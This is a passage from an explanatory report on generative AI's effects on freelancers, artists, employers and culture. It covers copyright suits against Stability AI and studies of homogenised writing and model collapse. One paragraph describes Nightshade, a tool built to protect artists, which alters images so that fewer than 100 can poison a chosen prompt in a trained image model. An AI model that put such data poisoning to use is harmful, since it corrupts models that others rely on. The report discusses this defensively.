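Stable Diffusion was the only one of the three image models with public weights. All three became available to the public within a few months of one another in 2022, and a client who wanted a cheap logo could get one from any of them, so the figures cannot show how much of the decline was due to Stable Diffusion. Counts of postings also don't measure pay or separate illustrators who lost routine work from those whose personal style other people imitated.

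Demand for freelance writing has continued to decline. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that over two years, postings for content writing on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Visual work as a whole did not collapse, since postings for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

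Skill has not always protected freelancers. In the experiments with support agents and writers, AI helped weaker workers most. This is good for beginners with secure jobs, but it can hurt experienced freelancers by shrinking their advantage over beginners. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in exposed fields saw their contracts and earnings fall at least as much as others did. However, Teutloff and colleagues found that demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices in fields where AI complements people, such as machine-learning programming.

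*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and 16 said that it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people. Thirteen were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. This helps designers who already have clients, but it also lets clients make logos without hiring a designer.

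Some of the decline may have had other causes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that a weak economy can also reduce demand for exposed work. Demirci and colleagues' comparison with manual jobs accounts for a general slump, but not for one that hits office work harder than manual work. The freelance evidence is still the clearest sign that generative AI has taken paid work from people, but it covers a small and unusually flexible part of the labour market, so its percentages should not be applied to office jobs in general.

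### The work that cheap text created

Chatbots save time for writers but not for the people who have to read the results. People who accept writing from strangers noticed this first.

On 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers written with the chatbot. The moderators said that many of these answers looked good but were wrong, and that people were posting them faster than volunteers could check them.

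The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions on 20 February 2023. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had received about 700 stories by people that month and 500 by machines. He blamed online promoters who recommended ChatGPT as a way to make easy money. He said the machine-written stories were bad, but they still took up his time. If an editor needs five minutes to recognise and reject each one, 500 stories take about 42 hours. The magazine reopened in March with new measures to filter submissions.

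Software maintainers had a harder job, because a false report of a security flaw can take hours to disprove. For years the curl project, whose free data-transfer program runs on billions of devices, paid people who found vulnerabilities in it. In the summer of 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless machine-written text and that only about 5 per cent had identified a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in rubbish.

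AI has helped curl as well. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools, which led to about 50 corrections. Rogers understood what he was sending, while the worthless reports mostly came from people who passed on a model's answer without being able to judge it. Most of Noy and Zhang's participants similarly handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing.

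Open-weight models did not start these disruptions. Stack Overflow's ban came almost three months before Meta announced LLaMA, and *Clarkesworld* closed submissions 11 days before LLaMA's weights leaked. ChatGPT was free and wrote better than any model people could download. Open models could now make such floods of text harder to stop, because there are no user accounts to close. But OpenAI does not seem to have prevented the flood of stories in 2023, so the practical difference may be small.

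People who never chose to use AI do much of the checking. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 10 per cent of the teachers who had not used chatbots had extra work because of them, largely because their students used them. Experiments that time only the writer don't measure this extra work. If a chatbot saves an employee 11 minutes on a report, but four colleagues each spend three more minutes on it because it is vaguer, the organisation loses a minute overall.

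### What open models add for employers

Employers that run an open model can save money, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier.

Price limited early adoption. In 2020 the company in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study set a limited budget for its assistant and stopped adding customer-support agents when it reached the agreed number. By 2024 price seems to have mattered less than employers' encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 41 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work where the employer did nothing to promote it, compared with 76 per cent where the employer simply encouraged them. For occasional office use, a cheaper model would probably make little difference to adoption.

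Firms whose programmers keep AI agents running all day have much larger AI bills. The financial technology company Revolut reportedly cut its coding costs by 90 per cent with open models. This figure does not come from a controlled experiment, and it is easy to misunderstand. If a firm spends £10 on AI for every £90 it pays its programmers, cutting the AI bill by 90 per cent reduces its combined spending on AI and programmers by 9 per cent.

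The saving also depends on how often the cheaper model fails, since somebody then has to put things right:

cost per task = price of running the model + chance of failure × cost of a failure

A firm might use an open model for routine work and pay for a better one when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per task and fails 10 per cent of the time, while an open one costs $1 and fails 30 per cent of the time. If repairing a failure takes $30 of a programmer's time, the open model is cheaper, at $10 per task on average, including repairs, compared with $13. If a repair takes $60 of that time, the closed model is cheaper, at $16 compared with $19. These figures are invented. The experiments above can't provide real ones because none of them gave some workers an open model and others a closed one.

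A firm that runs a large model itself also has to pay for the machines whether or not anyone is using them. Balston estimated that renting equipment to run Kimi K3 would cost £31,000 a month. If a closed service charged a hypothetical £25 per person a month, a firm would need about 1,240 employees for the two to cost the same. Smaller firms can use a smaller model or pay a hosting company for each request. The second option keeps some of the saving, but sends their data to an outside company again.

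In 2023 many Danish employers restricted ChatGPT, partly because they worried about confidential data. By late 2024 only about 6 per cent of workers in the 11 occupations said their employer prohibited chatbots, although bans remained more common in jobs that handle sensitive information, such as financial advice. A firm that runs a model on its own servers does not have to trust an AI company with customers' records. But a contract with a supplier or a policy on what staff may type into a chatbot seems to have been enough for most employers.

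Independence from a supplier is harder to put a price on. A firm that has built its work around a closed model must adapt when the developer changes or retires it, as criminal services that relied on OpenAI's older models had to do in January 2024. A firm that fine-tunes an open model on its best agents' conversations, as the call-centre software company did with GPT, can keep that version for as long as it likes. But it then has to maintain the model itself, and its preferred developer may stop publishing new ones.

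Open models may also affect employers that never download one. A closed developer has a reason to keep its prices down if it knows its customers could switch to a free model that is almost as good. Lower prices would make more tasks worth automating, and freelancers would lose some of that work whether their clients used open or closed models.

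## What did open image models do to artists?

Many of the illustrators who feared losing commissions to image models had not known that their work was being used to train the models. The best-known example is Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist who has illustrated games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Less than a month after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the website Lexica had collected more than 10 million pictures made with it, along with their prompts. About 93,000 of the prompts included Rutkowski's name, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci were each named in about 2,000 or fewer. Rutkowski later told the BBC that people had used his name more than 400,000 times across several image generators.

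### How a model learns a style

Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded captioned pictures through the links in LAION's list. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model tries to work out what noise was added, using the noisy picture and its caption. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error:

training error = average of (noise added − noise the model predicts)²

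The finished model makes a new picture by repeatedly predicting and removing noise. If many captions contain the same artist's name, the model learns to connect the name with what the pictures with those captions have in common, such as colours, brushwork and subjects. A user who adds the name to a prompt then gets a new picture with those features.

Rutkowski's work was unusually easy for the model to learn from. He had put many high-quality pictures online, mostly on the portfolio site ArtStation, and written English descriptions of them for people who use screen readers. The model could also use those descriptions to learn what each picture showed. An earlier image generator, Disco Diffusion, had offered his name as an example prompt, so users already knew to try it.

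Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work. In Stable Diffusion 2, released that November, his name no longer produced his style. But Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed this to a change in how the model encoded text and said nobody had filtered out the artists. Rutkowski's pictures may therefore have stayed in the training data.

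In 2023 a user called Lykon brought the style back with a LoRA, the kind of small add-on that people also used to depict celebrities. A LoRA is small because of the way it stores changes to the model. Suppose one table of weights has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them, whereas a LoRA stores only a correction, made by multiplying two narrow tables:

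new weights = original weights + B × A

If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, together they contain 16,000 numbers, 1.6 per cent of the original million. They fit in a small file that anyone with the main model can download and switch on.

Lykon offered to delete the add-on if Rutkowski asked. Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that this would not stop anyone else from making another.

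Fine-tuning also works for artists whose names have little effect on the original model's output. *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) describes how a user called MysteryInc152 fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert and published the result under an open licence. Prompts for the fine-tuned model had to include her name.

### Consent, payment, competition and credit

Lawyers for a group of artists who sued in 2023 complained on their website that AI companies had used the artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation" (quoted in Williams, *AI and Artists' IP*). These are three separate grievances, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

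In 2022 artists could not choose whether their work was included in the training data, and they could not have it removed. Carolyn Henderson, who manages the career of her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, emailed Stability AI asking it to remove his work and got no answer. The company's chief technology officer advised artists to contact LAION, a separate organisation, but deleting links from LAION's dataset would not have changed existing models.

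The survey *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024) suggests that artists are not wholly against models being trained on their work but object when companies profit from it. The painter James Lewis told the BBC that it would be fair to pay the artists who inspired a generated picture if they could be identified, but he thought that would be hard. Paying the same amount for every picture in the training collection would earn artists little. If a developer shared, say, $100 million among five billion pictures, each would earn 2 cents, and an artist with 200 pictures would get $4.

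Paying artists would also not stop imitations from competing with their work. A client who wants a dragon painted by Rutkowski may settle for a generated one. Such choices may explain some of the fall in freelance image work.

Rutkowski learned that he was losing credit when he searched for one of his own works and got other people's pictures with his name attached. He feared he would soon be unable to find his own work online. He thought it was "a cool experiment" for the people who typed his name, and he did not blame them. More recently, artists have had trouble proving that their work is theirs. An illustrator quoted in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) felt that people online now look at art mainly to work out whether AI made it.

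*AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (Jiang et al., 2023) lists reputational damage, economic loss, plagiarism and copyright infringement among the harms that artists reported. An artist can suffer the first two without a copyright claim, because copyright protects particular pictures and not a style. If someone makes a new picture of a dragon that looks like Rutkowski's work but copies none of his paintings, Rutkowski may lose a commission and still have no copyright case against that person.

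### Glaze and Nightshade

The University of Chicago researchers who developed Glaze, a program meant to prevent style imitation, surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all professional artists. *Glaze* (2023) reports that 97 per cent of the artists expected imitation by AI to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 88 per cent expected it to discourage new students. More than 89 per cent had taken action or planned to. The predictions came from people with strong views on the subject, so they are better evidence of alarm than of economic damage. But some of the alarm did harm itself. One participant had lost the motivation to post new work, and more than half of those taking action thought that showing less online would significantly affect their careers.

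Glaze lets artists keep posting. It changes a picture slightly, so that a person barely notices but an image model detects a different style. The program looks for the change that does this best:

minimise the distance between features(picture + change) and features(same picture in another style), while keeping the visible change below a set limit

Glaze alters a picture to change its features, the numbers a model uses to represent what the picture looks like. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures should then learn the wrong style. In its developers' tests, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92 per cent of the time, and more than 85 per cent when the imitator took countermeasures.

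The same group's Nightshade is more aggressive. It alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns a false connection, such as that "dog" means something that looks like a cat. Its developers found that fewer than 100 such pictures could spoil a chosen prompt in SDXL, Stability AI's 2023 model. So few are enough because any one subject makes up only a small share of even a huge training set. Other researchers have since found ways to weaken or remove this kind of protection, so artists cannot count on it to last. Neither program helps with pictures that a model developer or hobbyist has already downloaded unaltered.

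### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in California, seeking to represent all artists in the same position. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims that October, in his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023). He dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures with the US Copyright Office. The main claim he allowed to proceed was Andersen's claim that Stability AI had infringed her copyright by copying her registered works to train its model.

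The judge also asked the artists to explain their claim that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of the training pictures. The companies replied that five billion pictures could not fit into the program. They also noted that the artists had admitted a generated picture was unlikely to closely match any particular training picture.

The artists tried again with seven more plaintiffs, including Rutkowski, and a new defendant, Runway, which had helped to train and distribute Stable Diffusion. This time they quoted Mostaque as saying that Stability AI had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cited academic work in which Stable Diffusion reproduced some of its training pictures almost exactly.

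Mostaque's description can't be literally true, because the file is too small to hold a usable copy of every picture. Two gigabytes divided among five billion pictures is 0.4 bytes each. MIT Technology Review puts the number of pictures used in training at 600 million, which would allow 3.3 bytes each, roughly enough to store a three-letter word. The file could still contain copies of a few pictures, and a model is more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times in its training data.

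In August 2024 Orrick let the copyright claims against all four companies go ahead. He wrote in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) that the claims could proceed at that stage even if the model held the works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", a different medium from the originals.

In one claim, the artists argued that Stability AI had induced users to infringe copyright by distributing Stable Diffusion for free. The company answered that the model had many lawful uses, a defence that had once protected the makers of video recorders. Orrick thought the comparison did not fit, because video recorders were not built from copyrighted films. If the artists' account was correct, the model used protected parts of their work whenever anyone ran it.

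At this stage of a US case, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Orrick therefore let the artists' case proceed without deciding whether the weights contain their pictures. He also dismissed some claims for good, including one that Stability AI had illegally removed signatures and other copyright information. That claim required an identical copy, and the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works.

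More than two years later, the question is still open. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed the hearing where the parties will argue over the evidence. It is now set for 29 September 2027. There is no trial date, though the judge wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays.

### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

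The photo agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of taking 12 million pictures from its website without permission. Getty's case in London came to trial in June 2025, but Getty dropped its most important claims before the trial ended.

Getty had argued that Stability AI copied its pictures during training. Stability AI did not deny the copying but said it happened outside Britain, where British copyright law doesn't apply, and Getty could not prove otherwise. Getty also dropped a claim about the model's output after Stability AI agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* suggests another likely reason, that the generated pictures were not similar enough to Getty's.

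Getty's remaining argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids people to import or distribute if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion was not one. Barry Sookman (2025) quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

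This finding helps developers less than it seems to, because Getty had not argued that the model stored its pictures. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because nobody could have made it without copying Getty's pictures. The judge replied that an infringing copy has to be a copy, however it was made. The London case therefore did not test the evidence of memorised pictures that the artists in California rely on.

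Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with Getty's watermark. The judge called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on infringing copies. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* put the hearing in November 2026, and Mondaq had expected a decision in spring or summer 2027. Getty is also suing Stability AI in the United States, where most of the model's training took place.

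### Fair use, new artists and image marketplaces

American developers mainly rely on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, but two usually decide the case: whether the copier used the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for it. Developers argue that training takes general patterns from pictures to make different ones. In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used this defence against EVOX, whose claims cover about 104,000 car photographs. They also argued that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

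American courts have so far ruled differently on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that an appeals court rejected the fair use defence of ROSS, a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries. The court counted the loss of possible licence fees as harm to the market, which would help artists who want to be paid, but it expressly excluded generative AI from its ruling. Two Californian judges accepted fair use for language models trained on books, although one warned that a flood of AI output could harm the market enough to defeat the defence. Rutkowski's fear of disappearing among generated pictures resembles that argument, which does not require proof that the weights contain his paintings.

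*Everyone Can Be Picasso?* (2023) credits image models with letting people without training turn their ideas into pictures, but acknowledges that this may devalue professionals' hard work. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) describes a community of serious users who regard the prompt and the picture together as the artwork, and who write prompt templates for others to complete.

What artists think of AI seems to depend on how established they are and whether they have used it. In *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024), a study of novice artists, most of those who liked AI had disliked it before they tried it. They also found that getting a satisfying picture took real work. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a survey of visual artists in which 99 per cent disliked AI and 85 per cent refused to use it. Beginners have less to lose from imitation than people who spent years developing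 a style and now sell it.

The same paper mentions research in which generative AI increased artists' output and the value of their work. In one such study, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) measured value by how often people who saw a picture on an art-sharing site marked it as a favourite, rather than by price. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace that had begun to accept AI-generated pictures. Buyers benefited from a larger choice, but the newcomers crowded out sellers who did not use AI. Such marketplaces mostly sell general-purpose pictures, so the result may not apply to illustrators whom clients hire by name.

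### What public weights changed

All four complaints apply to closed models too. According to the artists' lawsuit, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick denies in part motion to dismiss* (2024), Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists and promoted it as a guide to the styles its service could produce. The list included Andersen, Ortiz and Rutkowski. Public weights mainly affect what anyone can do about the complaints afterwards.

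| Complaint | With a closed model | With public weights |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | The developer can retire a model trained on disputed work | Copies of the model stay in use |
| No payment | The developer could share its fees with artists | People who run their own copies pay no fees to share |
| Competition from imitations | The developer can block artists' names | Anyone can fine-tune a copy on one artist's work |
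| Loss of credit | The developer could label every picture | Users can leave the label off |

A closed developer might not do any of these things. But when Stability AI agreed to block the prompts in Getty's case, it could block them only on its own service, and people with their own copies of the model could still use those prompts. The difference between open and closed models is greatest for artists like Mengert, whose imitator needed only 32 pictures and a model he could alter.

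Openness has also helped artists in court. Because LAION had published its list, Andersen could search it for her name on the website Have I Been Trained, and Orrick accepted the results as enough for her claim to proceed. But this advantage depends on published data, and many developers now release weights without publishing the data.

In Britain, publishing the weights may increase a developer's legal risk. Smith found that Stability AI had "imported" Stable Diffusion by offering the weights for download there, as Paul, Weiss explain. If the Court of Appeal decides that the model is an infringing copy after all, the company could be liable for the downloads. The same rule would be harder to apply to the web version, which runs on servers abroad and never sends the weights to Britain.

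## Do the models make human culture more uniform?

Illustrators objected to pictures that imitated their work. Other people worried in 2023 that culture as a whole would become more uniform, because millions of people were starting to write and draw with the same few models.

In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, an essay for The Economist that April, Harari argued that AI threatened civilisation through its command of language. In his account, human rights, gods and money exist because people tell stories and write laws about them. He wrote that the printing press and radio only spread people's ideas, whereas AI "can create completely new ideas, completely new culture" (quoted in MindBlog's *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history*, 2023). A month earlier, in an essay that Berkowitz (2023) quoted in *AI Devouring Human Culture*, he had imagined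 AI digesting everything humans had made over thousands of years and producing political speeches, manifestos and "holy books for new cults". He wanted a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI, but people running downloaded models could easily ignore it.

Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* shared some of Harari's worry but not his trust in regulators, since a government that controlled AI might use it against disobedient citizens. One reader commented that people already have more text than they have attention for, so additional propaganda written by machines may not find readers. Another answered that a machine could befriend people one at a time over months, as some fraudsters already did.

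The worry that models will make culture bland is almost the opposite of Harari's fear that machines would make it alien to us. It follows more naturally from a view that *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) attributes to Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press. In their view, a model reorganises what people have already made and produces a version with some of the detail missing.

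### Variation, transmission and selection

In November 2023 Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues published *Machine Culture*, which allows for both outcomes. They describe culture as evolving through variation (people come up with different ideas), transmission (they learn ideas from one another) and selection (they keep some and drop others), and argue that machines are changing all three.

Their best example of new variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it calculated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose abruptly after that match. Players copied AlphaGo, but they also began to play moves that differed both from its moves and from those of earlier players. However, AlphaGo had learned largely by playing against itself, while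 the language models of the time, as Brinkmann and colleagues noted, mainly learned to reproduce human writing.

A later experiment tested when a machine's discovery lasts. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, none of the 195 people in the first generation of participants found the best strategy for a puzzle, but people could learn it and pass it on once it had been discovered. The puzzle had to be adjusted because, in pilot versions, people found the easy strategies without help and could not learn the ones that needed long, exact sequences of actions. People also have to notice that the new strategy works better, according to an earlier version of the study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025). An improvement is obvious in a game with a score, but much less obvious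 in fiction or religion.

Brinkmann and colleagues thought that chatbots might help to revive dying languages, but also that a model trained on little text in a language could wear away its distinctive features when people used the model to correct their writing. Cultural selection happens partly during training, when human raters choose between a model's answers. The ideas about languages were conjectures, and the paper did not estimate whether culture would become more or less varied overall.

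### Stories and essays written with AI suggestions

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each person to get no ideas from GPT-4, the option of one three-sentence idea, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers had been offered AI ideas.

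Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1 per cent and for usefulness by 9 per cent. "Usefulness" meant that a story suited its audience and might become a publishable book. Writers who scored badly on a word test of creativity gained the most, and those who scored well gained almost nothing.

To measure sameness, the researchers converted each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Two lists, *a* and *b*, are similar if they point in the same direction:

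cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

A score of 1 means the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts are unrelated. Doshi and Hauser multiplied the scores by 100 and compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Stories were 0.87 points more similar when writers could use one AI idea, and 0.72 points more similar when they could use five. The scores of stories that people wrote alone spanned 8.1 points, so the increase with one idea was about 11 per cent of that range.

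Doshi and Hauser compared the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model but readers get a narrower selection of stories. We can't tell from the experiment how far this would go with novels, or with writers who work on a text for months and consult several models.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared two kinds of model. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics over 100 sessions, with some writers doing several sessions. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on people's ratings of its answers. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it was used for. The researchers reduced every essay to its main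 points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped with that of other essays on the same topic.

| How people wrote the essays | Average overlap with other essays | Share of points that were distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.154 | 94.1% |
| With GPT-3 | 0.158 | 92.7% |
| With InstructGPT | 0.166 | 87.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped about 8 per cent more than essays people wrote alone. The small increase in overlap with GPT-3 could be due to chance. The InstructGPT essays also had the smallest share of distinct points, at every threshold the researchers used for how alike two points must be to count as one. The extra sameness came from the text that InstructGPT contributed, since the sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before.

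Fine-tuning on ratings probably explains the difference. If most raters prefer safe, well-organised answers, training makes those answers more likely and unusual ones less likely. Both models in the experiment were closed, but the finding is partly relevant to open ones. Meta published Llama 2 both as a raw model and in versions tuned for conversation, so a writer could choose the raw one, which most chatbot services don't offer. However, the InstructGPT model in the experiment, text-davinci-003, also generated most of the training examples for Stanford's Alpaca. An open model trained on a closed model's answers may learn to give similarly uniform ones.

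In both experiments a person was in charge and the model made suggestions, which *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes as the usual design in this research. Models can now do most of the writing, and these results don't show how much variety a person would add in that case.

### Do different models give different answers?

If people used many different models, it would matter less that each one gives similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether switching models makes the answers more varied. They gave more than 70 open and closed models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail.

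For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between a single model's answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o was 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

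Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, because developers keep their training details secret. They suggested that developers might be using the same data sources, or that some models' answers might have ended up in other models' training data.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the comparison exaggerated the effect. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of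 pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs expressing different ideas, a much smaller gap than the original comparison suggested.

They also reread the time metaphors and found one dominant idea, not two. The river appeared in 90.2 per cent of answers from 43 open-weight models, and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The river also appeared in 80.5 per cent of a new set of answers from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the models differed in age and the requests differed slightly in wording, the gap does not prove that open models are less imaginative. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

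Neither group knows how many people would have chosen a river. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may just be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but gave up because they suspected most participants had used a language model.

Rewording the request easily reduces some of the sameness. With the most effective wordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase, and most people probably don't phrase their requests this way.

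### Signs of change in published writing

Studies of published writing can show whether people's language has changed outside experiments, but the cause is harder to identify. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in English research abstracts. The traces were weaker in abstracts from after language models came into use. When the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, the traces faded much further, even in the recent ones. The researchers regard that result as an upper limit, because some authors don't use AI and others use it only for a few sentences. The change makes academic writing more alike, though authors may welcome it if reviewers used to hold their English against them.

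Writing may be losing variety more in style than in substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the core content stayed the same while the writing became simpler and more uniform. AI also affects some people's writing more than others'. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to the AI's text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale. The weaker writers in Doshi and Hauser's study also had the most to gain from the model, so the push towards uniformity may be strongest for people who find writing difficult.

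Researchers often measure these changes with embeddings, which can mislead. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that the scores reflect text length first. If AI changes how much people write, their texts can appear to converge even when their ideas have not. Doshi and Hauser's experiment is less open to this objection because they asked everyone to write eight sentences.

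### What happens when models learn from other models

Developers collect training text from the web, and models now write some of that text. Researchers warned in 2023 that this could make each generation of models narrower than the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the process model collapse. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and eventually their output barely resembles it.

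A simple case shows why. Suppose a computer has the heights of 100 people and summarises them as a bell curve, which needs only an average and a variance (a measure of spread). It throws away the measurements, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too small on average. With *n* heights in each sample:

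expected variance after *t* rounds = original variance × ((n − 1) ÷ n)ᵗ

With 100 heights, each round keeps 99 per cent of the expected variance, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

| Heights in each sample | Expected variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The average also drifts. If the original heights had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, after 100 rounds with samples of 100 the average will typically be about 8 centimetres from where it started. Nothing corrects the drift, because the computer no longer has the real measurements.

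Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the estimate, so the variance no longer shrinks on average. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that even then, the variance in any one series of rounds will eventually fall to zero. Once chance has made the heights nearly identical, later samples are nearly identical too, and the spread seldom recovers. A few series with very large variances keep the average up. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), biased estimates speed up collapse, so dividing by *n* makes the variance fall faster.

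Rare words and subjects can disappear more suddenly. If a dialect word occurs in one document in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model trained only on a sample that missed the word could not reproduce it. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events in the data are often the ones that matter to marginalised groups.

The researchers tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small open-weight model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next version on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture. The ninth generation after it produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original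 text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web does not normally replace the old text. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When they replaced the stories with the previous model's output, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story, but when they added that output to all the earlier text, the models did as well as the first one or better.

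The mathematics of a simpler kind of model shows why. If each round's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the output of round *i* is only about one part in *i* of the whole, and the squared error it adds is proportional to 1/*i*²:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

However many rounds follow, the total never exceeds that figure.

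This is a good answer to the prediction of runaway collapse, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the models that kept the old data still produced men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating machine-made data can also leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. The children's stories were also an odd stand-in for human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

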